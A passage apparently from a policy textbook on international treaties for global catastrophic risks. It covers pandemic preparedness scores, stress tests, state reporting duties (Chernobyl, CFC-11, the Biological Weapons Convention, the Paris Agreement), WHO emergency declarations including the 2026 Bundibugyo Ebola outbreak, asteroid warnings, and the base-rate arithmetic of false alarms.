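Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation scores correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. *Rethinking Pandemic Preparation* (Tess Aitken and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher index scores recorded a heavier burden of disease. Preparation is unlikely to have made the epidemic worse. Countries with good laboratories probably counted more of their cases and deaths, and the rich countries that score well also tend to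 have older populations, for whom the virus was much deadlier.

The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tried to correct for these problems in a 2022 study in *The Lancet*. They estimated true infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Age structure alone explained 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for such factors, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or deaths among the infected. Trust was a better predictor. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising trust in other people to that level would have prevented about 40%.

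Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different result. They used excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected, which include deaths not recorded as COVID-19. After adjusting for age and national income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. But the finding depended on one set of excess-death estimates and disappeared when they used figures from the WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had also worked on the index.

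The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many people died in countries with poor records, which nobody knows exactly. Preparedness may well have saved lives, but the scores did not predict well which countries would cope. An independent panel set up by the WHO concluded in 2021 that such measures of preparedness took too little account of political leadership, trust in institutions and the ability to adapt quickly.

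### What makes a test informative

A test is informative when its result is uncertain beforehand and would change what somebody does. Mild scenarios are uninformative because their results are predictable. Testers tend to take their worst case from the historical record, which is especially misleading for global catastrophes because the record contains so few. One remedy is the reverse stress test, which British financial regulators have required since 2010. A bank starts by assuming it has failed and works backwards to identify possible causes. A government could do the same for its food supply or power grid without having to agree on how likely the failure is.

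Operators usually assess their own systems first, as CERN did with the collider. To check these self-assessments, the nuclear stress tests added two layers of outside review. But outsiders are of limited help if they share the operator's assumptions. The IMF's own evaluation office found in 2011 that groupthink had contributed to the Fund's failure to warn of the financial crisis. ENSREG took a small step against groupthink by giving one of the eight seats on its peer review board to an Austrian, who represented the countries without nuclear plants. A treaty could go further and let sceptical states choose some of the test scenarios.

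Political decisions are the hardest part to test. In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope. But the exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, so ministers never had to decide whether to try to stop the virus early. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had no plan for a lockdown. The nuclear tests had a similar gap because they did not cover decisions beyond the plant site. The Fukushima accident forced more than 160,000 people to leave their homes, and officials had to decide when to tell them to go. An exercise can cover such decisions only if the people who would make them take part, with incomplete information and a deadline.

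## Requiring states to report

A state that carries out an impact assessment or stress test may never share the result with other countries unless a treaty requires it to. A reporting duty can take two forms. A periodic report describes a state's conduct over a fixed period, such as how much of a banned chemical its factories made last year. An urgent notification alerts other countries to an event, such as a reactor accident.

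A treaty on the plastic-eating microbes from earlier sections would need both duties. An annual report could show how many releases each country had licensed, but it would come too late to help a neighbour whose crops were already dying. The drafter has to settle five points for each duty.

| | Periodic report | Urgent notification |
|---|---|---|
| What | Routine conduct, including lawful conduct | An event above a set threshold |
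| When | On a fixed date | Within hours of the first credible sign |
| To whom | A treaty secretariat, and preferably the public | The states at risk, directly or through an agency |
| In what form | Standard tables, so that readers can compare countries and years | A short message at once, with details later |
| With what check | Expert review and independent measurements | Outside detection and a right to ask questions |

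Small differences in the wording of a reporting requirement can matter a great deal. If the deadline for a notification runs from the moment a government confirms an accident, the government can gain time by delaying confirmation. If a form lets a state leave a box blank when it has nothing to declare, nobody can later prove that the blank was a false declaration.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

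Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff found no leak at the plant, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet television briefly announced the accident that evening.

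A two-day delay matters because some protective measures work only if taken early. Iodine tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland, work best just before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April, relying on its own radiation measurements.

States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986. The negotiators could build on non-binding guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in January 1985. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October 1986. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Early Notification Convention* page lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

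A party must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" when an accident meets three conditions. The accident must involve a facility or activity on the convention's list, which includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located". It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The material must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The notice must give the nature, time and place of the accident, and the party must follow up promptly with details such as the cause, the quantity released and the weather forecast.

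The convention sets no radiation level for the third condition, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it matters to other states. That state must give notice "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours and requires only the data the state already has. The list leaves out nuclear weapons, but states may report accidents with them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

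The IAEA must pass on any notification it receives, but the convention gives it no power to investigate an accident that a government denies. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of failed talks, unless the other party opted out of these procedures when it joined. Uzbekistan opted out in 2025, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

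The convention has had few serious tests. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gave the IAEA information on the first day, but with so little detail that the agency's head flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more.

A harder case came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked governments for information, but none reported an accident. The French radiation-safety institute IRSN calculated that the source was probably between the Volga and the Urals. It thought that a release of that size in France would have required protecting people within a few kilometres. Russia denied that its plants were responsible. The amounts reaching the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that knew of the accident could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

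That threshold is too high for an early-warning treaty. Other countries would want to know about a serious accident even if it did not harm them, because the next one might. A better rule would require a report whenever an accident calls for protective measures in the country where it happened.

### Why governments stay silent

Governments often lose by reporting. Importers may stop buying the country's food, as many did after Chernobyl, tourists may stay away, and ministers and officials may take the blame. Governments also stay silent to protect military secrets. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Some governments don't report an event because they don't know about it. A country without radiation monitors or a good laboratory may miss it, and equipment and training will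 then help more than the threat of a penalty.

For a government that does know, let R be the loss from reporting, F the loss from being found out after staying silent, and p the chance of being found out. If the government considers only these losses, it will report when R is less than p × F.

Suppose an honest report would cost a country $2 billion in lost trade. If other countries discovered a cover-up, they would impose the same trade bans and also stop trusting the country's inspectors, for a total cost of $5 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $500 million, and the government will probably keep quiet. At 80%, the expected cost of silence is $4 billion, twice the cost of reporting. The two options cost the same at 40%.

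A treaty can change the chance of discovery, the cost of being found out, or the cost of reporting. With a 10% chance of discovery, being found out would have to cost a government more than $20 billion before it did better to report, and states rarely agree to penalties on that scale. Reducing the cost of reporting is often easier. If trading partners promised not to ban goods from unaffected regions, and this cut the loss from $2 billion to $400 million, the government would do better to report even at a 10% chance of discovery. National regulators similarly treat companies that confess more leniently than companies they catch. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), the political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons note that self-reporting works only if those who report can expect milder punishment or less scrutiny. The same problem arises with disease outbreaks, because the countries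 that report first face trade and travel bans.

Outside detection raises p and does not need the suspected government's consent. The Soviet Union kept Chernobyl secret for only two days because the fallout reached Swedish instruments. The convention makes limited provision for such detection by letting a party that has no nuclear activities, and borders a nuclear state outside the convention, ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system.

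Detection has to be fast and public to have much effect. American intelligence learned of the Mayak explosion long before the public did, but kept it quiet. A minister who expects the truth to come out in ten years may reasonably assume that they will have left office by then.

The comparison also treats the government as a single decision-maker. But a plant manager may hide an accident from the ministry for the same reasons that the ministry might hide it from the world, so a state can unknowingly send an inaccurate report.

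### The CFC-11 case

The best-documented example of outsiders catching a false total comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties report their production and consumption of these chemicals every year. They must report even the amounts they make as raw material for other chemicals, though the treaty does not limit those amounts (Reimann 2026). Parties can tighten the controls as the science advances, and they had agreed to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11, a CFC used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006.

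Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but with no new production the leaks should shrink and the amount in the air should fall faster each year. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found from measurements at remote sites around the world that the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that global emissions rose from 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%.

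The team then looked for explanations other than higher emissions. Winds high in the atmosphere affect how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, and simulations suggested that changes in these winds might account for as much as half of the apparent rise. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced this only when northern emissions increased.

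Builders might also have been demolishing more old buildings full of CFC-11 foam, but this would explain the rise in emissions only if the share of old CFC-11 escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. Emissions from demolition should also have risen first in rich countries, and emissions in the United States had fallen. After 2012, air samples at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, and winds had carried this air from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

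Finding the source required instruments closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers worked backwards from pollution peaks, using weather data to simulate how plumes travel, as they explain in *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* (Dialogue Earth). Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not trace the rest because too few stations elsewhere were near possible sources.

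In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, about the level before the rise. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, compared with 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes in 2008–2012.

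The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, since the fall came before the economic slowdown of the COVID-19 pandemic. But the inspectors found far less illegal production than the instrument readings implied, and much of it remains unexplained. China's earlier reports may have been honest, because a government can report only the production it knows about. By the start of 2020, the new foam had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's store of CFC-11, and it will keep leaking for decades.

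The first paper appeared five years after the rise began, and it took another year for anyone to identify a source region. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but few other global dangers would allow so much time. CFC-11 is also unusually easy to detect because it has no natural source, stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the planet. Air monitoring can't detect a virus in a laboratory freezer or an AI model on a company's servers.

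Even this monitoring is now at risk. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). When the treaty's parties met in Kigali that November, they faced a similar puzzle, a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. The UN's Ozone Secretariat says the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, partly because of disputes over arrangements with host countries.

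### Biological weapons and climate reports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

Suspicion over Sverdlovsk was one reason the parties agreed in September 1986 to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. The reports cover matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The convention does not require them. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 but left out the enormous secret weapons programme it was running.

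About half of the parties submitted a report in a typical year in the early 2020s. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, consider the reports promising but limited by low participation, doubts about their accuracy and completeness, and a lack of analysis. Many reports are also not public. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists the countries that have reported, but readers can open a report only if the country has agreed. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a working group on strengthening the convention held its ninth session in August 2026, with confidence-building and transparency among its seven topics.

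Both p and F from the earlier comparison are low, because the reports are unlikely to reveal an omitted laboratory and a state that sends nothing faces almost no penalty. The reports still have some use, since a state that declares its laboratories honestly gives others less reason to suspect them, but the governments that do this are the ones that cause the least concern.

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a stronger reporting system. Each party must report every two years on its emissions and its progress towards its own target, although the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. Independent experts review the reports, and other governments can then question the party in public. The first reports were due at the end of 2024.

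By November 2026, 140 of more than 190 parties had submitted their first report, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had gone on to the questioning stage. These figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference. The UN climate chief Simon Stiell confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that the conference did not adopt the draft, but the dispute was over policy and does not affect the count. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

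Participation in emissions reporting is probably higher partly because the duty is binding, poorer countries get money to help prepare their reports, and emissions are less secret than biological defence. Outsiders can also roughly check a country's emissions against its fuel use, whereas nobody can estimate its pathogen research from trade statistics. The reviewers may point out errors and gaps, but they cannot tell a government that its target is too weak.

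### Whether reporting changes conduct

A government might behave better if it has to report regularly on its conduct, even if nobody can punish it. The best evidence comes from human rights law. Parties to the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining and then every four years. A committee of experts questions each government and publishes recommendations.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) compared the review histories of 154 parties between 1988 and 2014 with a score for how well each country protected people against torture, killings and similar abuses two years later. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ. A single review had an effect of about 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review was associated with an improvement of about 0.235, a little less than Argentina's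 improvement between 2004 and 2005, when a new president purged the military and police leadership.

Countries that report often might have improved anyway. Creamer and Simmons adjusted for income, democracy, past abuses and other differences, but acknowledged that they could not rule out unobserved factors. A fairly small hidden difference, just over 0.1 on the same scale, would make the result statistically insignificant by the usual standard.

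The improvement does not seem to depend on honest reports. Autocracies often submitted reports that hid problems, and at the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties had never submitted even their first report. But each report gave local groups a chance to send the committee their own accounts, called shadow reports, and the committee typically received more than five for every government report. Creamer and Simmons's other article describes more ways reporting can help, such as by teaching officials the skills to carry out reforms and letting them learn from the process.

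These findings give some support to periodic reports on slow, routine work, such as inspecting laboratories or training emergency staff. They give much less support to urgent notification, because the benefits built up over several reviews, which takes more than a decade at four-year intervals. The benefits were also averages, and one laboratory could still release a pandemic virus even if laboratory safety improved modestly on average.

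Torture also leaves victims and families who can contradict the government. A near-accident in a secret laboratory may have only a few witnesses, all of whom have signed confidentiality agreements. A treaty could let laboratory workers and independent scientists submit shadow reports, but it would have to protect them from dismissal and from prosecution under secrecy laws.

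## Turning reports into an early warning

An early-warning system turns reports and other signs of danger into an alarm in several steps. First, someone notices a signal, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths. Investigators verify it by testing samples or questioning the government concerned, and experts judge how dangerous it is. An authorized official then declares an alarm. Finally, governments, companies and the public have to hear the alarm and respond.

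Any of these steps can fail. A doctor may mistake a new disease for malaria, or a laboratory may use a test that cannot detect it. Experts may ask for more proof than they can get in time. The official may hesitate because an alarm would hurt the affected country's economy, and governments may ignore the alarm. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a committee that can meet within a day cannot help if nobody has noticed the outbreak.

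### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Annex 2 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* contains a flow chart for deciding which events to report. A government must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and any new type of human influenza, even if it finds only one case. For other events, including diseases that nobody can identify, officials answer four questions:

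1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

Officials can answer these questions without a diagnosis. If several nurses at one hospital die of an unknown fever in the same week, the event is both serious and unusual, so the government has to report it even if the cause is still unknown. Governments commonly stay silent because they fear trade bans, but a serious risk of such bans counts as a yes to the fourth question and is therefore a reason to report.

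The deadline is the weak point because it runs from the end of the government's assessment, not from the first death. The regulations expect national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a clinic that suspects nothing will not send a report. Under amendments reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), officials who know too little to answer the four questions "should" keep the WHO informed, whereas the earlier wording was "may".

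Even if a government has not reported an event, the WHO can use unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors' networks, and ask the government to verify the information. The government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. If it refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify this. The WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

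The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC, the formal alarm. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If they agree that the event is a PHEIC, an emergency committee of outside experts advises on what to recommend to governments. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General then decides, even if the country objects.

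Amendments in force since 19 September 2025, except in countries that rejected them, added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". When COVID-19 emerged, the regulations did not define a pandemic, and Think Global Health describes the new level as a way to raise a louder alarm. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
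- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. But most of the amended provisions apply equally to both levels of emergency, and the Director-General's recommendations are not binding at either.

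### COVID-19

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in the first half of December 2019. On 30 December the city's health authorities sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices soon leaked online. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website and from ProMED, an online network for reporting disease. It used the rule on unofficial sources to ask China for information the next day, and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

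Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split, so the Director-General did not declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases. The independent panel that later reviewed the response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

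Those eight days mattered less than what governments did afterwards. The independent panel called February 2020 a lost month. On 11 March the Director-General described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning under the regulations. By then, 114 countries had reported about 118,000 cases. Italy had announced a national lockdown on 9 March, the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

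If infections double every week, 100 infections become about 220 in eight days and 6,400 in six weeks. An earlier declaration would have saved the eight days, but governments that waited six weeks after the declaration might well have waited after an earlier one. The signal was clear enough for a government that took it seriously to act on. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member but remembered SARS well, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

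### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri Province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus that the standard testing machine cannot detect (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026).

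The national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples on 14 May and identified the species the next day. The DRC then declared an outbreak. Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from the DRC the same day and a second, apparently unconnected case on 16 May.

On 17 May the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC after consulting both governments. Three days later he told the press that he was the first Director-General to do so before convening an emergency committee (WHO 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

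There were only ten confirmed cases at the time, eight in the DRC and two in Uganda, though the DRC also had 246 suspected cases. In the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros reasoned that the high share of positive samples and the two unconnected cases in Uganda pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. He applied precaution by treating the missing information as a reason to act. The WHO was still following up with both countries about their official notifications when it announced the emergency.

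| | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | First half of December 2019 | 24 April 2026 |
| WHO learns of an unexplained illness | 31 December 2019 | 5 May 2026 |
| Scientists identify the virus | Early January 2020 | 14–15 May 2026 |
| Director-General declares a PHEIC | 30 January 2020 | 17 May 2026 |
| Time from WHO's first alert to PHEIC | 30 days | 12 days |

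The alarm came quickly once the WHO had the information, but the virus had been spreading since long before then. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, counted 20 days between the first known patient's symptoms and the first positive test. Many people were probably infected before that patient. A Red Cross report cited in allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) described widespread fear in Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths with similar symptoms. Nobody has confirmed that those people had Ebola.

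In August the WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic sequencing dated the start of Congo's Ebola outbreak to February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. American government modellers reached a similar date by simulating outbreaks that began with one infected person and keeping those that matched the number of deaths by 24 May (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, 2026). If 50 people had died by then, the virus most likely reached humans around 19 February, and if 200 had died, around 29 January. On the 19 February estimate, the virus spread for 12 weeks before anyone identified it.

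The same simulations suggest that the delay made a large outbreak much more likely. Mooring and colleagues assumed that health workers would isolate 70% of patients from 24 May. If 50 people had died by that date, 6% of the simulated outbreaks reached 10,000 cases within three months. If 200 had died, which is roughly equivalent to starting the response later, 42% did. The virus did not seem to spread unusually easily, so the modellers attributed the danger mainly to the outbreak's size when it was detected.

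By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A week later there were more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, and the PHEIC was still in force (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)). Uganda did far better. By the emergency committee's second meeting, it had gone without a new case since 16 July (the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026)). Early detection explains only part of the difference, because responders in the DRC also faced armed conflict, strikes by unpaid health workers and public distrust.

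Better surveillance might have picked up the virus sooner. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region that BEACON, an open-access monitoring network, had flagged. Nobody has explained those clusters, so they may or may not be related. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing the American aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak detection around the world. It is hard to say how much any one gap mattered in Ituri. Preparedness scores can also give a country credit for having a provincial laboratory even if that laboratory has the wrong test.

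### Inconsistent declarations

The Director-General's speed in 2026 broke with earlier practice. During an Ebola epidemic in the same part of the DRC in 2018–2020, the emergency committee advised against a declaration three times, the third time after the virus had reached Uganda. The Director-General declared a PHEIC in July 2019, after about 2,500 cases and nearly 1,700 deaths. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO knew of the outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, when almost 1,000 people had died.

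Committees have treated other diseases just as unevenly. The committee on MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of diagnosed patients, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration. In July 2022 nine members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, and Tedros declared an emergency anyway. Lucia Mullen and colleagues found in *An Analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020) that the committees applied the three criteria inconsistently and did not explain their reasoning clearly.

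Some of this inconsistency comes from vague criteria, since reasonable experts can disagree about whether an event is "extraordinary". But committees have also considered the consequences of a declaration. In June 2019 the acting chair of the Ebola committee said that there was little to gain from declaring an emergency and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. That concern is sensible, but acting on it makes declarations less informative. If the WHO does not declare an emergency, other governments cannot tell whether the experts think the danger is small or the likely reaction too harmful.

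A treaty could separate these decisions by having a scientific panel publish its judgement of the danger on a fixed schedule and a political body decide what to recommend. The 2026 procedure instead moved towards relying on one official who can act quickly. This worked well with a Director-General who was willing to use the power, but the regulations set no time limit for a more hesitant successor to act.

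### Travel bans on countries that report

When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, the WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. An American order took effect the next day. It temporarily barred certain foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to the CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026). The order covered South Sudan even though that country had reported no cases.

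Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak* lists restrictions by several countries in Africa and North America and reports that Tedros urged governments on 31 May to reconsider them. In June the United States asked European countries to impose similar restrictions, but a European Commission spokesperson saw no evidence they were necessary (Polity, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). The Dutch airline KLM had already cancelled its flights to Uganda because of the restrictions. The DRC's health minister called the bans "discriminatory", though he admitted that his country's initial response had been inadequate, according to The Washington Times (2026).

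The WHO argues that bans push travellers towards unmonitored border crossings and make it harder to send in staff and supplies. It also said that such measures "have no basis in science", which is too strong as a general claim. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the closure of Wuhan delayed the COVID-19 epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. A ban can therefore delay the spread of a virus, and a government may reasonably want that delay when there is no vaccine.

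Travel restrictions harm the country that gave the warning. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reports that Tedros made a similar point about Uganda, which had reported its Ebola cases openly.

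Misdiagnosis and the wrong test explain most of the DRC's delay in reporting in 2026, and there is no good evidence that fear of bans contributed. But other governments saw Uganda report quickly, control the virus and still lose flights and visitors. In the earlier calculation, each ban raises the loss that the next country expects from reporting.

### The asteroid threshold

Asteroid warnings depend much less on anyone's discretion. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a voluntary group of observatories and space agencies, grew out of UN recommendations in 2013. It issues a notice when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

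Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and its orbit showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of a collision passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its notice two days later. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February.

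A rise and sudden fall like this can happen without any mistake, as observations improve. Early observations show only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line. If the line is a million kilometres long, the Earth lies on it, and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%, because the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. An asteroid that will miss can therefore look most dangerous shortly before astronomers rule out a collision.

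A numerical threshold worked for the asteroid 2024 YR4 because orbits follow well-understood physics, several groups could calculate the probability from the same public data, and no country had anything to lose by reporting it. In an outbreak, however, nobody can calculate the chance that eight confirmed Ebola cases will become 12,000, and the best data usually belong to a government with reasons to withhold them.

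The threshold also does not help with asteroids that nobody has seen. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people. It had approached from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes could not detect it.

Health authorities could still use part of the method by counting events that a clinic can observe. A rule might require a report whenever two health workers at the same hospital die of an undiagnosed fever within a week. Such a rule would not have required anyone in Mongbwalu to suspect Ebola. But it would produce many false alarms, since health workers sometimes die of malaria.

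### False alarms and graded warnings

Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a dangerous outbreak. Its warning system raises an alarm in 90% of the years with an outbreak and in 5% of the years without one. Most of its alarms will be false, even though the system seems accurate.

Over 10,000 such years, there would be 100 outbreaks, and the system would detect 90 of them. In the other 9,900 years it would raise 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms would be true, or about 15%:

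(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

An alarm is still valuable because it raises the estimated probability of an outbreak from 1% to 15%. If there is no alarm, the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

Improving detection barely changes the share of alarms that are true. If the system caught every outbreak, the share would rise only to 17%. Cutting false positives from 5% to 1% of safe years would instead raise it to 48%. For a rarer danger, with a base rate of one in 1,000 years, fewer than 2% of the original system's alarms would be true. For a danger with no historical record, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, nobody can measure any of these rates reliably.

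Whether a 15% chance justifies action depends on what the action costs. If an early response would prevent $10 billion of losses, a 15% chance of preventing them is worth up to about $1.5 billion on average. Sending investigators and test kits costs far less than that, so the government should send them after every alarm. A border closure that cost $5 billion would not be worthwhile at this stage.

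A second check can justify stronger measures. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. The chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is real is then about 77%, and a response is worth up to $7.7 billion. That justifies the expensive measure, and the second check has kept the government from adopting it in response to about 470 false alarms.

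The second check also misses nine real outbreaks, so a negative result should reduce alarm without ending the investigation. In Ituri, the 20 negative samples gave almost no information about Bundibugyo virus, because the test could not detect it. Outbreaks also grow while checks are under way, so a sensible system starts the cheap measures immediately, without waiting for the second check.

This arithmetic is a reason to have several levels of alarm, with the lowest one easy to reach. For many years the WHO could either declare a PHEIC or not, with no level in between. In January 2020 the divided COVID-19 committee criticised this and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. Negotiators of the 2024 amendments discussed an "early action alert" for events that did not yet qualify as a PHEIC, but dropped it and added only the pandemic emergency, which is harder to reach. The WHO does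 publish outbreak notices and risk ratings below the PHEIC level, but governments have no agreed way of responding to them.

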